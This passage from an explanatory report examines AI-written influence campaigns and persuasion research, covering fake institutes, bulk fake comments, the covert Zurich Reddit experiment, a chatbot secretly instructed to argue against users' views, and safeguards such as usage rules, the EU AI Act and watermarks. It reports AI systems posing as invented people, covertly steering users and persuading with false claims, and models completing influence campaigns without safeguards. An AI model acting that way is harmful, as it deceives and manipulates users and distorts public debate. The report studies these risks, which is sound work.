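The International Burke Institute described itself as a community of experts in Israel, and its website claimed that they included Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that users in Russia generated posts to promote the institute. Investigators checked 36 articles on its site and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The site credited one article, a study of migration, to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry.

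A reader who answered the critical questions for expert opinion would find that Howell is an expert, but not in migration, and that she did not write this article. But answering them takes some research, which each reader would have to do separately. The operator only has to invent an institute once and can then use it to support any number of messages.

The institute's own accounts had few followers, though its operators' Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 each. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Three. AI contributed little, since ChatGPT wrote the promotional posts but not the website's articles.

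### Comments to public bodies

Government agencies often have to invite public comments before they change a rule, so bulk messages have a guaranteed recipient. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

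The data scientist Jeff Kao found that about 1.3 million of these comments came from a single set of sentences with interchangeable phrases. This was a template system whose slots held synonyms instead of goals or experts. Because the sentence structure stayed the same, Kao could group the comments and identify them as one campaign.

Language models remove that clue. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used one to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them through a federal website. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments the government received. In a survey, people did no better than chance at telling them from human comments. Weiss later withdrew the comments he had submitted.

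The model was GPT-2, which is primitive by current standards, so generating convincing comments has not been difficult for years. Bulk submissions also leave the work of checking to the recipient. Reading 22 million comments at one minute each would take more than 360,000 hours, and an agency can't ignore them all because some are from real people with something useful to add.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

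Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI-written comments on Reddit's Change My View forum. Over about four months, they posed as ordinary users and posted more than 1,700 comments from multiple accounts. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025.

Some comments were written as if by people with relevant experience, all of them invented, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, a second language model had guessed the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the user being answered from that user's earlier posts. Users gave the comments more than 100 of the marks that the forum uses to show that a comment changed someone's view.

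In the experiment, a researcher reviewed each comment for harmful content before it was posted, but let the false identities through because they were part of the design. An invented counsellor makes an argument from position to know look stronger than it is, and the reader has no practical way to check whether the counsellor is real.

The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and its users had not agreed to take part. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results.

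### Did any of these campaigns use argumentation schemes?

None of these campaigns is known to have used explicit argumentation schemes. In the published accounts, operators asked for a topic, a political slant, a tone or a number of posts, but not for a scheme such as argument from expert opinion or argument from consequences. Investigators publish only some of the prompts, so they could have missed or omitted a few that asked for a scheme.

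Many of the messages would still fit a scheme. Fake grassroots posts imply an argument from popular opinion, and articles by Dr Godsin rely on his authority.

The Kenyan case suggests why an operator might not bother with schemes. A scheme would have helped the user choose an argument, but the user had already decided on the messages and their topics. The user wanted Claude to turn them into 50 posts that sounded spontaneous, and also ran this process for retail brands.

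### Do models keep making the same arguments?

Messages can differ in wording and still make the same few points. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Argument Collapse* with 195 *New York Times* debates, in which invited writers had answered questions such as whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. The researchers gave the same questions to five language models from different companies and compared the main argument of each essay.

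Their measure is the share of arguments that nobody else in the same group made. Larger groups contain more chances of a match, so the researchers compared samples of equal size. If a group has n arguments and d of the others match a particular one, the probability that it has no match in a random sample of m is:

P(unique) = C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose two of nine writers make the same argument and the sample size is five. For each of these two, the probability that none of the other four writers in the sample makes the same argument is C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35/70, or one half. For a writer whose argument nobody shares, the probability is 1. The group's score is the average of these probabilities over all its arguments.

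Human writers scored 65.3 percent and the models 3.4 percent. When writing about cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument, and others wrote about religious ritual or how standards differ between cultures. The difference was smaller in longer essays from the magazine *Boston Review*, where people scored 78.6 percent and the models 18.4 percent.

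The comparison probably overstates how varied ordinary people's arguments are. Editors invited the human writers and presumably wanted them to disagree, while each model received only the question.

Asking for variety made the models' arguments much more varied. When the researchers told each model to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible, 45 to 82 percent of the arguments were unique, depending on the model, and Gemini's percentage was higher than the human one. But each model typically found only about half of the arguments that people made. Together, the five models found 98.1 percent of the arguments that several people shared and 67.8 percent of those that only one person made.

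Asking a model to imitate different people did less to vary its arguments. The researchers described a human writer's main argument, background and tone, and asked the model to write as that person. Among essays with the same main argument, 18.4 percent of a model's supporting points were unique across the different writers it imitated, compared with 41.0 percent for people. A campaign that describes 30 audiences to a model may therefore get much the same argument for each one.

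Naming a scheme in the prompt might produce more variety, because an argument from expert opinion needs different premises from one based on sunk costs. Kim and colleagues did not test this. Naming a scheme could change how a message supports its point without changing the point itself.

Automatic review could also make the problem worse. The researchers tried six programs that score or compare texts, and all of them tended to rank essays with common arguments above those with unusual ones. A system that generates many drafts and keeps the one with the highest score might therefore discard the most original.

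### Does this weaken a campaign or narrow public debate?

Repetitive arguments can expose a campaign meant to look like many independent people, because investigators can use the similarity to connect accounts. Anthropic noticed the French agency's sites publishing almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, although in that case the operator had reused the text deliberately.

For most campaigns the harm is probably small. Each reader sees only a few of the messages and may never notice that they make the same point. An operator who wants more variety can ask for it or supply the arguments, as the Kenyan user did. A campaign may also want everyone to hear the same point, especially if repetition makes it more believable.

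The effect on public debate could be more serious, because it can happen without anyone deceiving others. If thousands of people ask a few models to help them write to an agency or a newspaper, the same reasonable points may appear again and again while unusual ones disappear. Kim and colleagues found that people's supporting points referred to a specific case or a concrete measure more often than models' did. These details are often the most useful part of a public comment, since an agency will already know the general arguments.

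The evidence for this is indirect. The models wrote their essays alone, whereas people who use AI can add their own experience and reject what it suggests. The researchers did not measure whether arguments in real newspapers or public consultations have become less varied. They also did not compare the quality of the arguments, and some of the rare ones may be rare because they are bad.

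## How much do such messages change minds in real life?

No large field trial has tested messages built on argumentation schemes, so the best evidence comes from two experiments on AI persuasion in general. In one, AI systems changed people's views more than champion debaters did. In the other, a chatbot quietly argued against its users' views on one policy for eight weeks and hardly changed those views.

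### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. They compared the results with those of a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

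The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, followed the fact-heavy information strategy described earlier.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
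| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last advantage comes from a separate comparison within one experiment, so that row implies a slightly larger AI effect than the others.)

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. It improved their results by about one point, which was not significant.

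The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that this result may not apply to ordinary donations, because the canvassers were asking for fractions of a pound. That seems right, since it is much easier to give away a bonus you have just received than to make a monthly payment from your bank account.

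The effects also faded. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments again, between 5 and 10 months after their conversations, AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When people from the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

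### Speed and quantity

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To test whether this mattered, the researchers delayed the AI's replies and kept them to about the debaters' length. The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The limits also reduced the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims explained only 75 percent, which suggests that false claims also helped to persuade people.

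This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers assigned people at random to the limited or unlimited AI. But the limits changed speed and length together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation. They still did as well as the limited AI, which made more than twice as many.

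### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

The field experiment is by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot platform with the usual features, such as web search and voice conversations, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After people had used it for about four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight:

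- 1,422 used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own position on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
- 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

The model had a hidden instruction to raise UBI only when a conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, and at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. Participants knew that the study might expose them to persuasive information, but not that the chatbot had this instruction.

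| Effect on views of UBI | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points in a hypothetical vote | 1 | 21 |

A standard deviation measures how spread out people's views are. If views follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations moves someone in the middle past about 1 percent of other people, and a shift of 0.36 moves them past about 14 percent.

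Velez and colleagues describe the smaller effect as statistically significant, but only just. They used a one-sided test, which can detect a shift only in the intended direction, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The effect on the hypothetical vote could easily be zero, since its interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

### Why one conversation did ten times as much

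Part of the difference is that many people never encountered the argument. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned UBI to only a third of the people it was meant to persuade. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to the platform for all three groups. Even so, 40 percent of the hidden-persuasion group finished the experiment without any mention of UBI.

The instruction raised the share of people who received an argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives an estimate of the effect on the people it reached:

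0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Low exposure therefore explains a factor of about two, and the remaining factor of about five needs another explanation.

Length is one likely reason. The sentences that named UBI totalled 54 words in a typical hidden-persuasion conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing is another, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, whereas the hidden arguments could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people who'd had an opening for UBI in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, about twice as large. The researchers did not plan that comparison and the people in it were not a random group, but it fits the fading in the experiments with debaters. It is unclear how much of the open conversation's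 effect would have lasted, because Velez and colleagues cancelled a second survey after finding such a small effect in the first.

Extra exposure did not seem to help. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for UBI received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views changed no more. However, even the top third averaged fewer than two such conversations, so this was a weak test of repetition.

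### What the results mean for a message built on a scheme

The AI was not told to use an argumentation scheme in either experiment, and the conversations with debaters are very unlike a typical scheme-based message. ArguMessage's two email security messages quoted earlier have 23 and 47 words, contain one or two claims, and cannot respond to an objection. Such messages lack the speed and quantity that seem to explain AI's advantage over human experts.

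The UBI argument is a much closer match. It was about as long, usually gave the reader one brief reason, and was easy to skim past. The chatbot may well have written arguments from positive consequences, such as "Regular payments would give people time to retrain, so they are worth considering", although nobody labelled its arguments by scheme. Its small effect is therefore a better guide to what one short message can do than the 13 points AI achieved in conversation.

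It is an imperfect guide to the effect of health messages. If a person had a view, the chatbot argued against it, whereas most health messages encourage people to do something they already think is a good idea. Someone who wants lower blood pressure may need only a reminder and a practical suggestion. But the chatbot's users had asked it a question and were presumably reading the answer, which is more attention than most leaflets get.

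A single message is only modestly less persuasive than a conversation if people read it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, notes that conversations were 41 to 52 percent more effective than single messages in the large British experiments, so the single messages kept about two thirds of the effect. But the researchers had paid people to read them. In real life, far more of the potential effect is lost because people don't read the message than because it isn't a conversation.

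Behaviour is even harder to change. The exercise reminders described earlier worked no better with a persuasive paragraph than without one, although they went to people who already used an activity monitor.

### From a million recipients to 500 people

The effect of a campaign depends on how many people it reaches as well as on how persuasive it is:

people who shift = recipients × share who read × share of readers who shift

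Suppose a campaign sends a message to a million people. If 5 percent read it and 1 percent of those readers change their minds, the result is:

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 500 people

These percentages are invented, and small changes in them matter a good deal.

| Share who read | Share of readers who shift | People who shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 50 |
| 5% | 1% | 500 |
| 5% | 2% | 1,000 |
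| 20% | 1% | 2,000 |

The calculation also leaves out people the message puts off. If it puts off 0.3 percent of readers, the net gain falls from 500 to 350. If the effect fades as much as AI's did in the experiments with debaters, only about 70 of the original 500 will still hold their new view several months later.

Doubling readership and doubling persuasiveness have the same effect in this formula, but readership varies much more in practice. The most-viewed of the six Russian tweets in the previous section had more than 2,600 times as many views as the least-viewed. The best persuasion strategy in the British experiments was only about one and a half times as effective as the worst. Once its argument is reasonably good, a campaign with a fixed budget will therefore usually gain more from finding an audience than from refining the argument.

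### The sceptics' case

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful for a campaign but not transformative. Writing the text costs almost nothing, so most of the $48 to $75 must go on reaching people.

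*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI were as persuasive in the real world as in experiments, its effects should be easy to see by now. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have volunteered their attention and tend to trust the chatbot. Outside experiments, recipients have not agreed to listen and may suspect the sender's motives.

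The American midterm elections of November 2026 gave campaigns a chance to use such systems on voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that can hold thousands of text conversations a day, using campaign-approved material. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the political texting industry expected these chatbots to be revolutionary, while others thought that political texts were annoying and that AI would not improve them.

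Tadepalli cites one campaign in which only 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. For a million voters, that would be 17,000 replies and 1,700 to 3,400 longer exchanges. The open conversation about UBI moved participants' hypothetical vote by 21 points. If the longer exchanges had the same effect, the campaign would gain roughly 360 to 710 supporters, at least for a while. A very persuasive system with a very small audience would therefore end up close to the 500 in the example above.

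Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of this but did badly, and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If the advertisements had worked, he argues, Republicans should have beaten their polls. But using AI to make an advertisement doesn't necessarily make its argument more persuasive. Polls can also be wrong for many other reasons, and the final polls would already have included anyone who had changed their mind by then. The results are good evidence against a huge effect, but a shift of half a point could easily have gone unnoticed.

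Competing messages are another reason to expect smaller effects. In the experiments with debaters, each person heard from one persuader and nobody replied for the other side. A real voter hears from opponents, friends and the news, often after reading the message. In the study of conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues, a conversation that corrected the AI's false claims more than reversed the AI's original effect. Opposing campaigns that use equally good systems might largely cancel each other out, although a campaign with much more money or better access to AI would still have an advantage.

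People may not raise the relevant subject. On Velez and colleagues' platform, only about 0.7 percent of conversations during the experiment concerned the midterms, even though voting was weeks away when the experiment ended. People who do discuss politics with a chatbot are probably more interested in politics than most, and their views tend to be harder to change.

### The case for worry

The sceptics are mostly right about average effects, but a small average effect can still matter. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. If 500 of his voters there had switched to Al Gore, the margin would have changed by 1,000 and Gore would have won. Very few national elections are that close, but there are many local contests and referendums, and a campaign that sends cheap messages in all of them needs to succeed only occasionally. Velez and colleagues accept that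 effects as small as the ones they found could matter in a close election.

Getting people's attention is also much less of an obstacle for a company whose product they already use. Suppose ten million voters use a chatbot, and its owner adds a hidden instruction like the one about UBI. If the estimated shift of 1 percentage point were correct, 100,000 of them would change their vote. That estimate is too uncertain to rely on, and opinions on UBI were probably easier to change than opinions of a well-known candidate would be. But an effect that would be disappointing for a leaflet could be serious for a widely used product.

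A determined operator would also be less restrained than the researchers. Their chatbot mentioned UBI only briefly, and not at all when there was no natural opening. The researchers only gave the model an instruction and had not trained it to be more persuasive. Linch expects people who use AI for harm to lie as well, and so thinks the covert Zurich experiment on the Change My View forum was unethical but more realistic for that reason. Its AI accounts, which had invented identities, reportedly changed minds more often than 98 percent of real users. In an earlier OpenAI test, GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile when paid raters judged arguments like those on the forum. The two percentiles measure different things, and the forum's users had invited others to change their minds, so the comparison does not show how much the lying helped.

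Readers may not be very good at spotting false claims. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also linked as closely as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot. A false expert in a scheme-based message could therefore easily go unnoticed, at least by readers who do not look the expert up.

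Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that an attempt that seems to fail can still create doubt, or influence vulnerable people the tests did not include. Suppose a message claims that eating less salt makes blood pressure medicine unnecessary. If 50,000 people read it and one in 10,000 stops taking the medicine, five people are in danger. A survey of average attitudes would almost certainly miss them and might record the campaign as a failure.

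Attitude surveys can also miss damage to trust. A reader who discovers that the cardiologist in a message does not exist may keep the same opinion of salt but become more suspicious of real cardiologists. If so, some of the harm from other people's deception would fall on health services. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Users of the persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or continue using it. Their stated trust in the platform did not fall measurably, and they used it about as much. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people reported more trust in AI if it had argued for a conspiracy theory than if it had argued against one. Deception may therefore increase trust unless people notice it, in which case it may damage trust.

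### What evidence would decide between the two cases?

The most useful experiment would send real messages to people who had not agreed to read them, and measure what those people thought or did weeks later. The difficulty is its size. For a yes-or-no question on which people are evenly split, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d:

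n ≈ 4 / d²

In the example, 500 of the million recipients is 0.05 percent, so d is 0.0005 and each group would need about 16 million people. An ordinary trial with a million recipients would almost certainly miss a real effect of this size. The lack of visible effects in elections and field studies is therefore strong evidence against large effects, but little evidence against one this small.

A better design would send the control group a neutral message that looked the same until opened. Researchers could then compare people who opened the persuasive message with people who opened the neutral one. In the example, the difference among readers is 1 percent, so each group would need about 40,000 readers. If 5 percent of recipients opened the message, that would take 800,000 recipients per group. Surveying so many people would be expensive, but a health service could use records it already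 keeps, such as how many readers booked a blood pressure check. Asking people's views beforehand would reduce the number needed, because researchers could account for some of the variation between them.

To test schemes, the trial would need many messages for each scheme, as before, and some messages that gave the same advice without an argument. Without the latter, it would show whether messages work but not whether the schemes contribute anything. Some recipients should also get a reply from the other side, and some should get a message every week for several months. If the effect vanished once people heard a reply, or was the same after ten messages as after one, the sceptics' case would be much stronger. If it grew with each message and lasted after people heard a reply, sending many messages would be more dangerous than it now appears.

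Researchers would also have to look beyond the average, for example by checking whether a small group of readers had changed a great deal. They could ask about trust in doctors, experts and public bodies as well as views on the subject of the message. A survey would have to be enormous to find one reader in 10,000 who stops taking a medicine, so prescription records or reports from doctors would be more useful.

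A health service can run most of this ethically with honest messages, but it could not send patients false ones to see who believed them. The effect of honest health advice also may not predict that of political deception. The best source of evidence on such deception would be platforms' records of who saw a covert campaign's posts. Researchers could compare those people with similar users who happened not to see the posts, but this would be less reliable than a randomised trial, because people who follow a propaganda account may already agree with it.

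## What can reduce the risk?

Safeguards can apply when a language model writes a message, when someone publishes it, when a platform distributes it and when a reader sees it. Most have had little testing against real campaigns.

### Company rules on political messages

OpenAI's main rule on political persuasion, set out in its *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Nobody may use the company's models to produce campaign texts, emails or posts in bulk, to decide which voter should get which message, or to run a public campaign chatbot. The ban covers messages for particular groups of voters even if a person reads each one before it goes out. A candidate may still ask ChatGPT for help with a speech. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the American midterms,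 repeats the rule and also bans political advertisements on its own platform.

Anthropic's current rules are mainly about deception. In 2024 it prohibited all use of its models for political campaigning and lobbying. By April 2026 it had relaxed this ban, and Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes creating campaign content as a legitimate request. Anthropic still prohibits deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence politics and false information about voting.

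OpenAI's rule would forbid a health charity from generating 200 honest messages, each for a different audience, in favour of a ballot measure to tax sugary drinks. Anthropic's rule seems to allow it. A rule about scale also stops honest campaigns, but it is easier to enforce than one about honesty, because a company can see how many messages a user generates and often can't tell whether they are true.

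Anthropic tested its rules with 600 prompts, half harmful and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time, making about one mistake. The company also simulated longer conversations in which a user works step by step towards an influence operation. The scores fell to 94 percent for Opus and 90 percent for Sonnet. These conversations are closer to what real operators do, so the lower scores are probably more realistic.

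In a further test, models had to plan and run an influence campaign by themselves. With safeguards, Anthropic's latest models at the time refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half. The models could evidently do much of this work, so the protection came from their training and safeguards.

A company's rules cover only its own models, and campaigns were using chatbots to text voters during the midterms despite OpenAI's ban. The threat reports also show that companies catch some operations only after those operations have published a lot of material.

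The best-supported safeguard at this stage is Costello and colleagues' accuracy instruction, which greatly weakened arguments for conspiracy theories and left arguments against them about as effective as before. It hinders an honest persuader very little, unlike a rule about scale. But it depends on whoever controls the model's instructions wanting accurate answers.

### Persuasion in the laboratories' safety frameworks

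The leading AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they watch for in new models and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks have not treated persuasion consistently.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's explanation that the framework is for severe harms and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI thought many of these risks needed society-wide solutions. The blogger found this argument unconvincing. Fortune (2025) reported other criticism of the removal, along with a comment from Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

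OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements and uses as its safety framework under both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and defines it to include influence operations and election interference.

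But the framework covers manipulation in much less detail than the other three risks, which are cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Each of those has three tiers, with examples of what a model at each tier could do. Manipulation has no tiers, and OpenAI calls its approach to it "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release is a better defence against influence operations than testing it beforehand. This is reasonable up to a point, because the threat reports repeatedly describe ordinary writing used for a deceptive plan, and a test of the model alone would not reveal the plan. Under this approach, though, no particular level of persuasive ability would delay a release.

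Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a capability level that a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that severe harm could reasonably be expected. Reaching this level would trigger a review, and Google would release the model only if it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

This level is also exploratory, and it is hard to say what would count as reaching it. The AI systems in the experiments with elite debaters changed beliefs systematically, by about 13 points, but most of the effect had disappeared months later. The framework leaves open whether that is "substantial". Google DeepMind (2026) describes a more concrete method for testing manipulation. Researchers measure people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to one of three conditions (material without AI, an AI with no explicit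 instruction to steer them, or an AI explicitly instructed to do so). They then measure attitudes again and see what people do.

Google recommends only moderate security for models at this level, partly because it expects "social defenses" to work against large-scale misuse. OpenAI similarly relies on what happens after release, so both companies are counting on safeguards that act after a model has generated a message.

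OpenAI's position may change again. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework after a model reached external systems during a cybersecurity test.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU AI Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities have applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

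The ban on manipulation in Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies only if an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

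Using an AI system to invent Dr Marsh and have her recommend less salt is deceptive, but the ban probably doesn't apply, because eating a little less salt does most people no harm. The ban probably does apply if the invented Dr Marsh tells patients that they can stop taking their blood pressure medicine. Political messages are harder to classify, because it is unclear when a changed vote counts as significant harm.

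Violations are also difficult to prove, because small effects are hard to detect and no individual can be sure they would have decided differently without the message. The ban will be easiest to enforce against a system whose instructions openly call for deception or one that has obviously hurt somebody.

The ban can still affect how companies build their products. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the Commission advises that developers of AI agents may need to design safeguards against harmful manipulation from the start.

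### Labels and watermarks

Article 50 of the Act deals with honesty about the use of AI. It has three duties that matter for persuasive messages:

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious | The company that provides the system | 2 August 2026 |
| Label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest | Whoever publishes the text | 2 August 2026 |
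| Mark AI output so that software can recognise it | The company that provides the system | 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older systems |

The transition period seems to have just ended. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives 2 December 2026 as the date for marking.

The duty to label text applies only to content that has had no human review or editorial control, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* (2026). A newspaper that checks an AI-written article and takes responsibility for it does not have to label it. This gives publishers a reason to check what they publish, and readers probably benefit more from that checking than from a label. The rule does little about propaganda sites whose operators already lie about who they are.

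The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code that companies can follow to meet their obligations on machine-readable marks. Anthropic signed the code. *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Claude models launched since 2 August put an invisible watermark in their text worldwide, and that the mark can survive copying and some editing.

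A text watermark works by slightly changing which words a model chooses. In one common design, a secret rule divides the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and the model leans towards one half. Ordinary text should contain about 50 percent favoured tokens. If a text has n tokens and g of them are favoured, a detector calculates how surprising that would be for unmarked text:

z = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2)

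Suppose the watermark raises the favoured share to 60 percent. Then z works out at 0.2√n, so the evidence gets stronger as the text gets longer:

| Length of text | z | Chance that unmarked text scores this high |
|---|---|---|
| 60 tokens (about 45 words) | 1.5 | 1 in 16 |
| 200 tokens (about 150 words) | 2.8 | 1 in 430 |
| 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) | 6.3 | Less than 1 in a billion |

The 60 percent figure is invented, and Anthropic's method may differ, but any watermark of this type is weak in short texts. Because of this weakness, the code doesn't require a watermark in text under 200 tokens, according to the law firm Freshfields. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, told Euractiv that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts, as Uuk reports.

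Most scheme-based messages, including ArguMessage's, are shorter than that, as are most tweets and text messages. A long comment to a government agency will exceed the limit.

Even a perfect watermark would reveal only that an AI helped with the text. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, points out that the marks can appear on human writing that Claude has edited, and that Anthropic had not yet published its detection tools as of August. The mark also doesn't identify a user or a conversation. If ten accounts post marked comments, a detector could show that Claude was probably involved in all ten, but not whether one operator or ten people wrote them. In the fake public comments and grassroots posts, the more serious deception was that one operator posed as many people.

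An agency that used watermarks to filter comments would also make mistakes. About 4 million of the 22 million net neutrality comments were real. If each had been 200 tokens long and written without AI, the detector in the table would have wrongly flagged about 9,000 of them.

### Political advertising and bots

The EU has separate rules for political advertising, which have applied in full since 10 October 2025. An advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political, names the sponsor and indicates whether the sponsor used targeting. Online advertisers may use personal data to target people only if those people supplied the data themselves and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions or religion, is illegal for this purpose. Sponsors from outside the EU may not run political advertisements in the three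 months before an election.

These rules apply whether a person or a machine wrote the advertisement. They would prevent most of the targeting in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, which used people's politics to tailor messages to them. That targeting worked no better than a generic message, so honest campaigns may lose little by following the rules. The rules would restrict a system such as ARGUS much less, because it writes for an imagined opponent and needs no personal data. Foreign operators who hide their identity are already breaking the rules, so enforcement depends on finding them.

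Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. Operators can comply by clearly stating that the account is a bot. The law covers accounts that run almost entirely without a person, so it fits an undisclosed campaign chatbot much better than AI-written text that somebody posts by hand.

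The state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act instead requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. It focuses on catastrophes, which OpenAI's framework describes as single incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An influence campaign that moved a few thousand votes would probably not qualify.

### Can software detect persuasion?

Platforms could try to use software to detect persuasive AI text. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, built a benchmark called Persuaficial to test how well this works. They had four language models produce new versions of persuasive passages written by people. The models paraphrased each passage, made its persuasion more subtle or more intense, or wrote a new text from a one-sentence summary. This produced about 65,000 texts in six languages.

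Four language models then acted as detectors and labelled each text as persuasive or not. Half of the texts in each test were persuasive. The researchers scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are persuasive) with recall (the share of persuasive texts that the detector flags):

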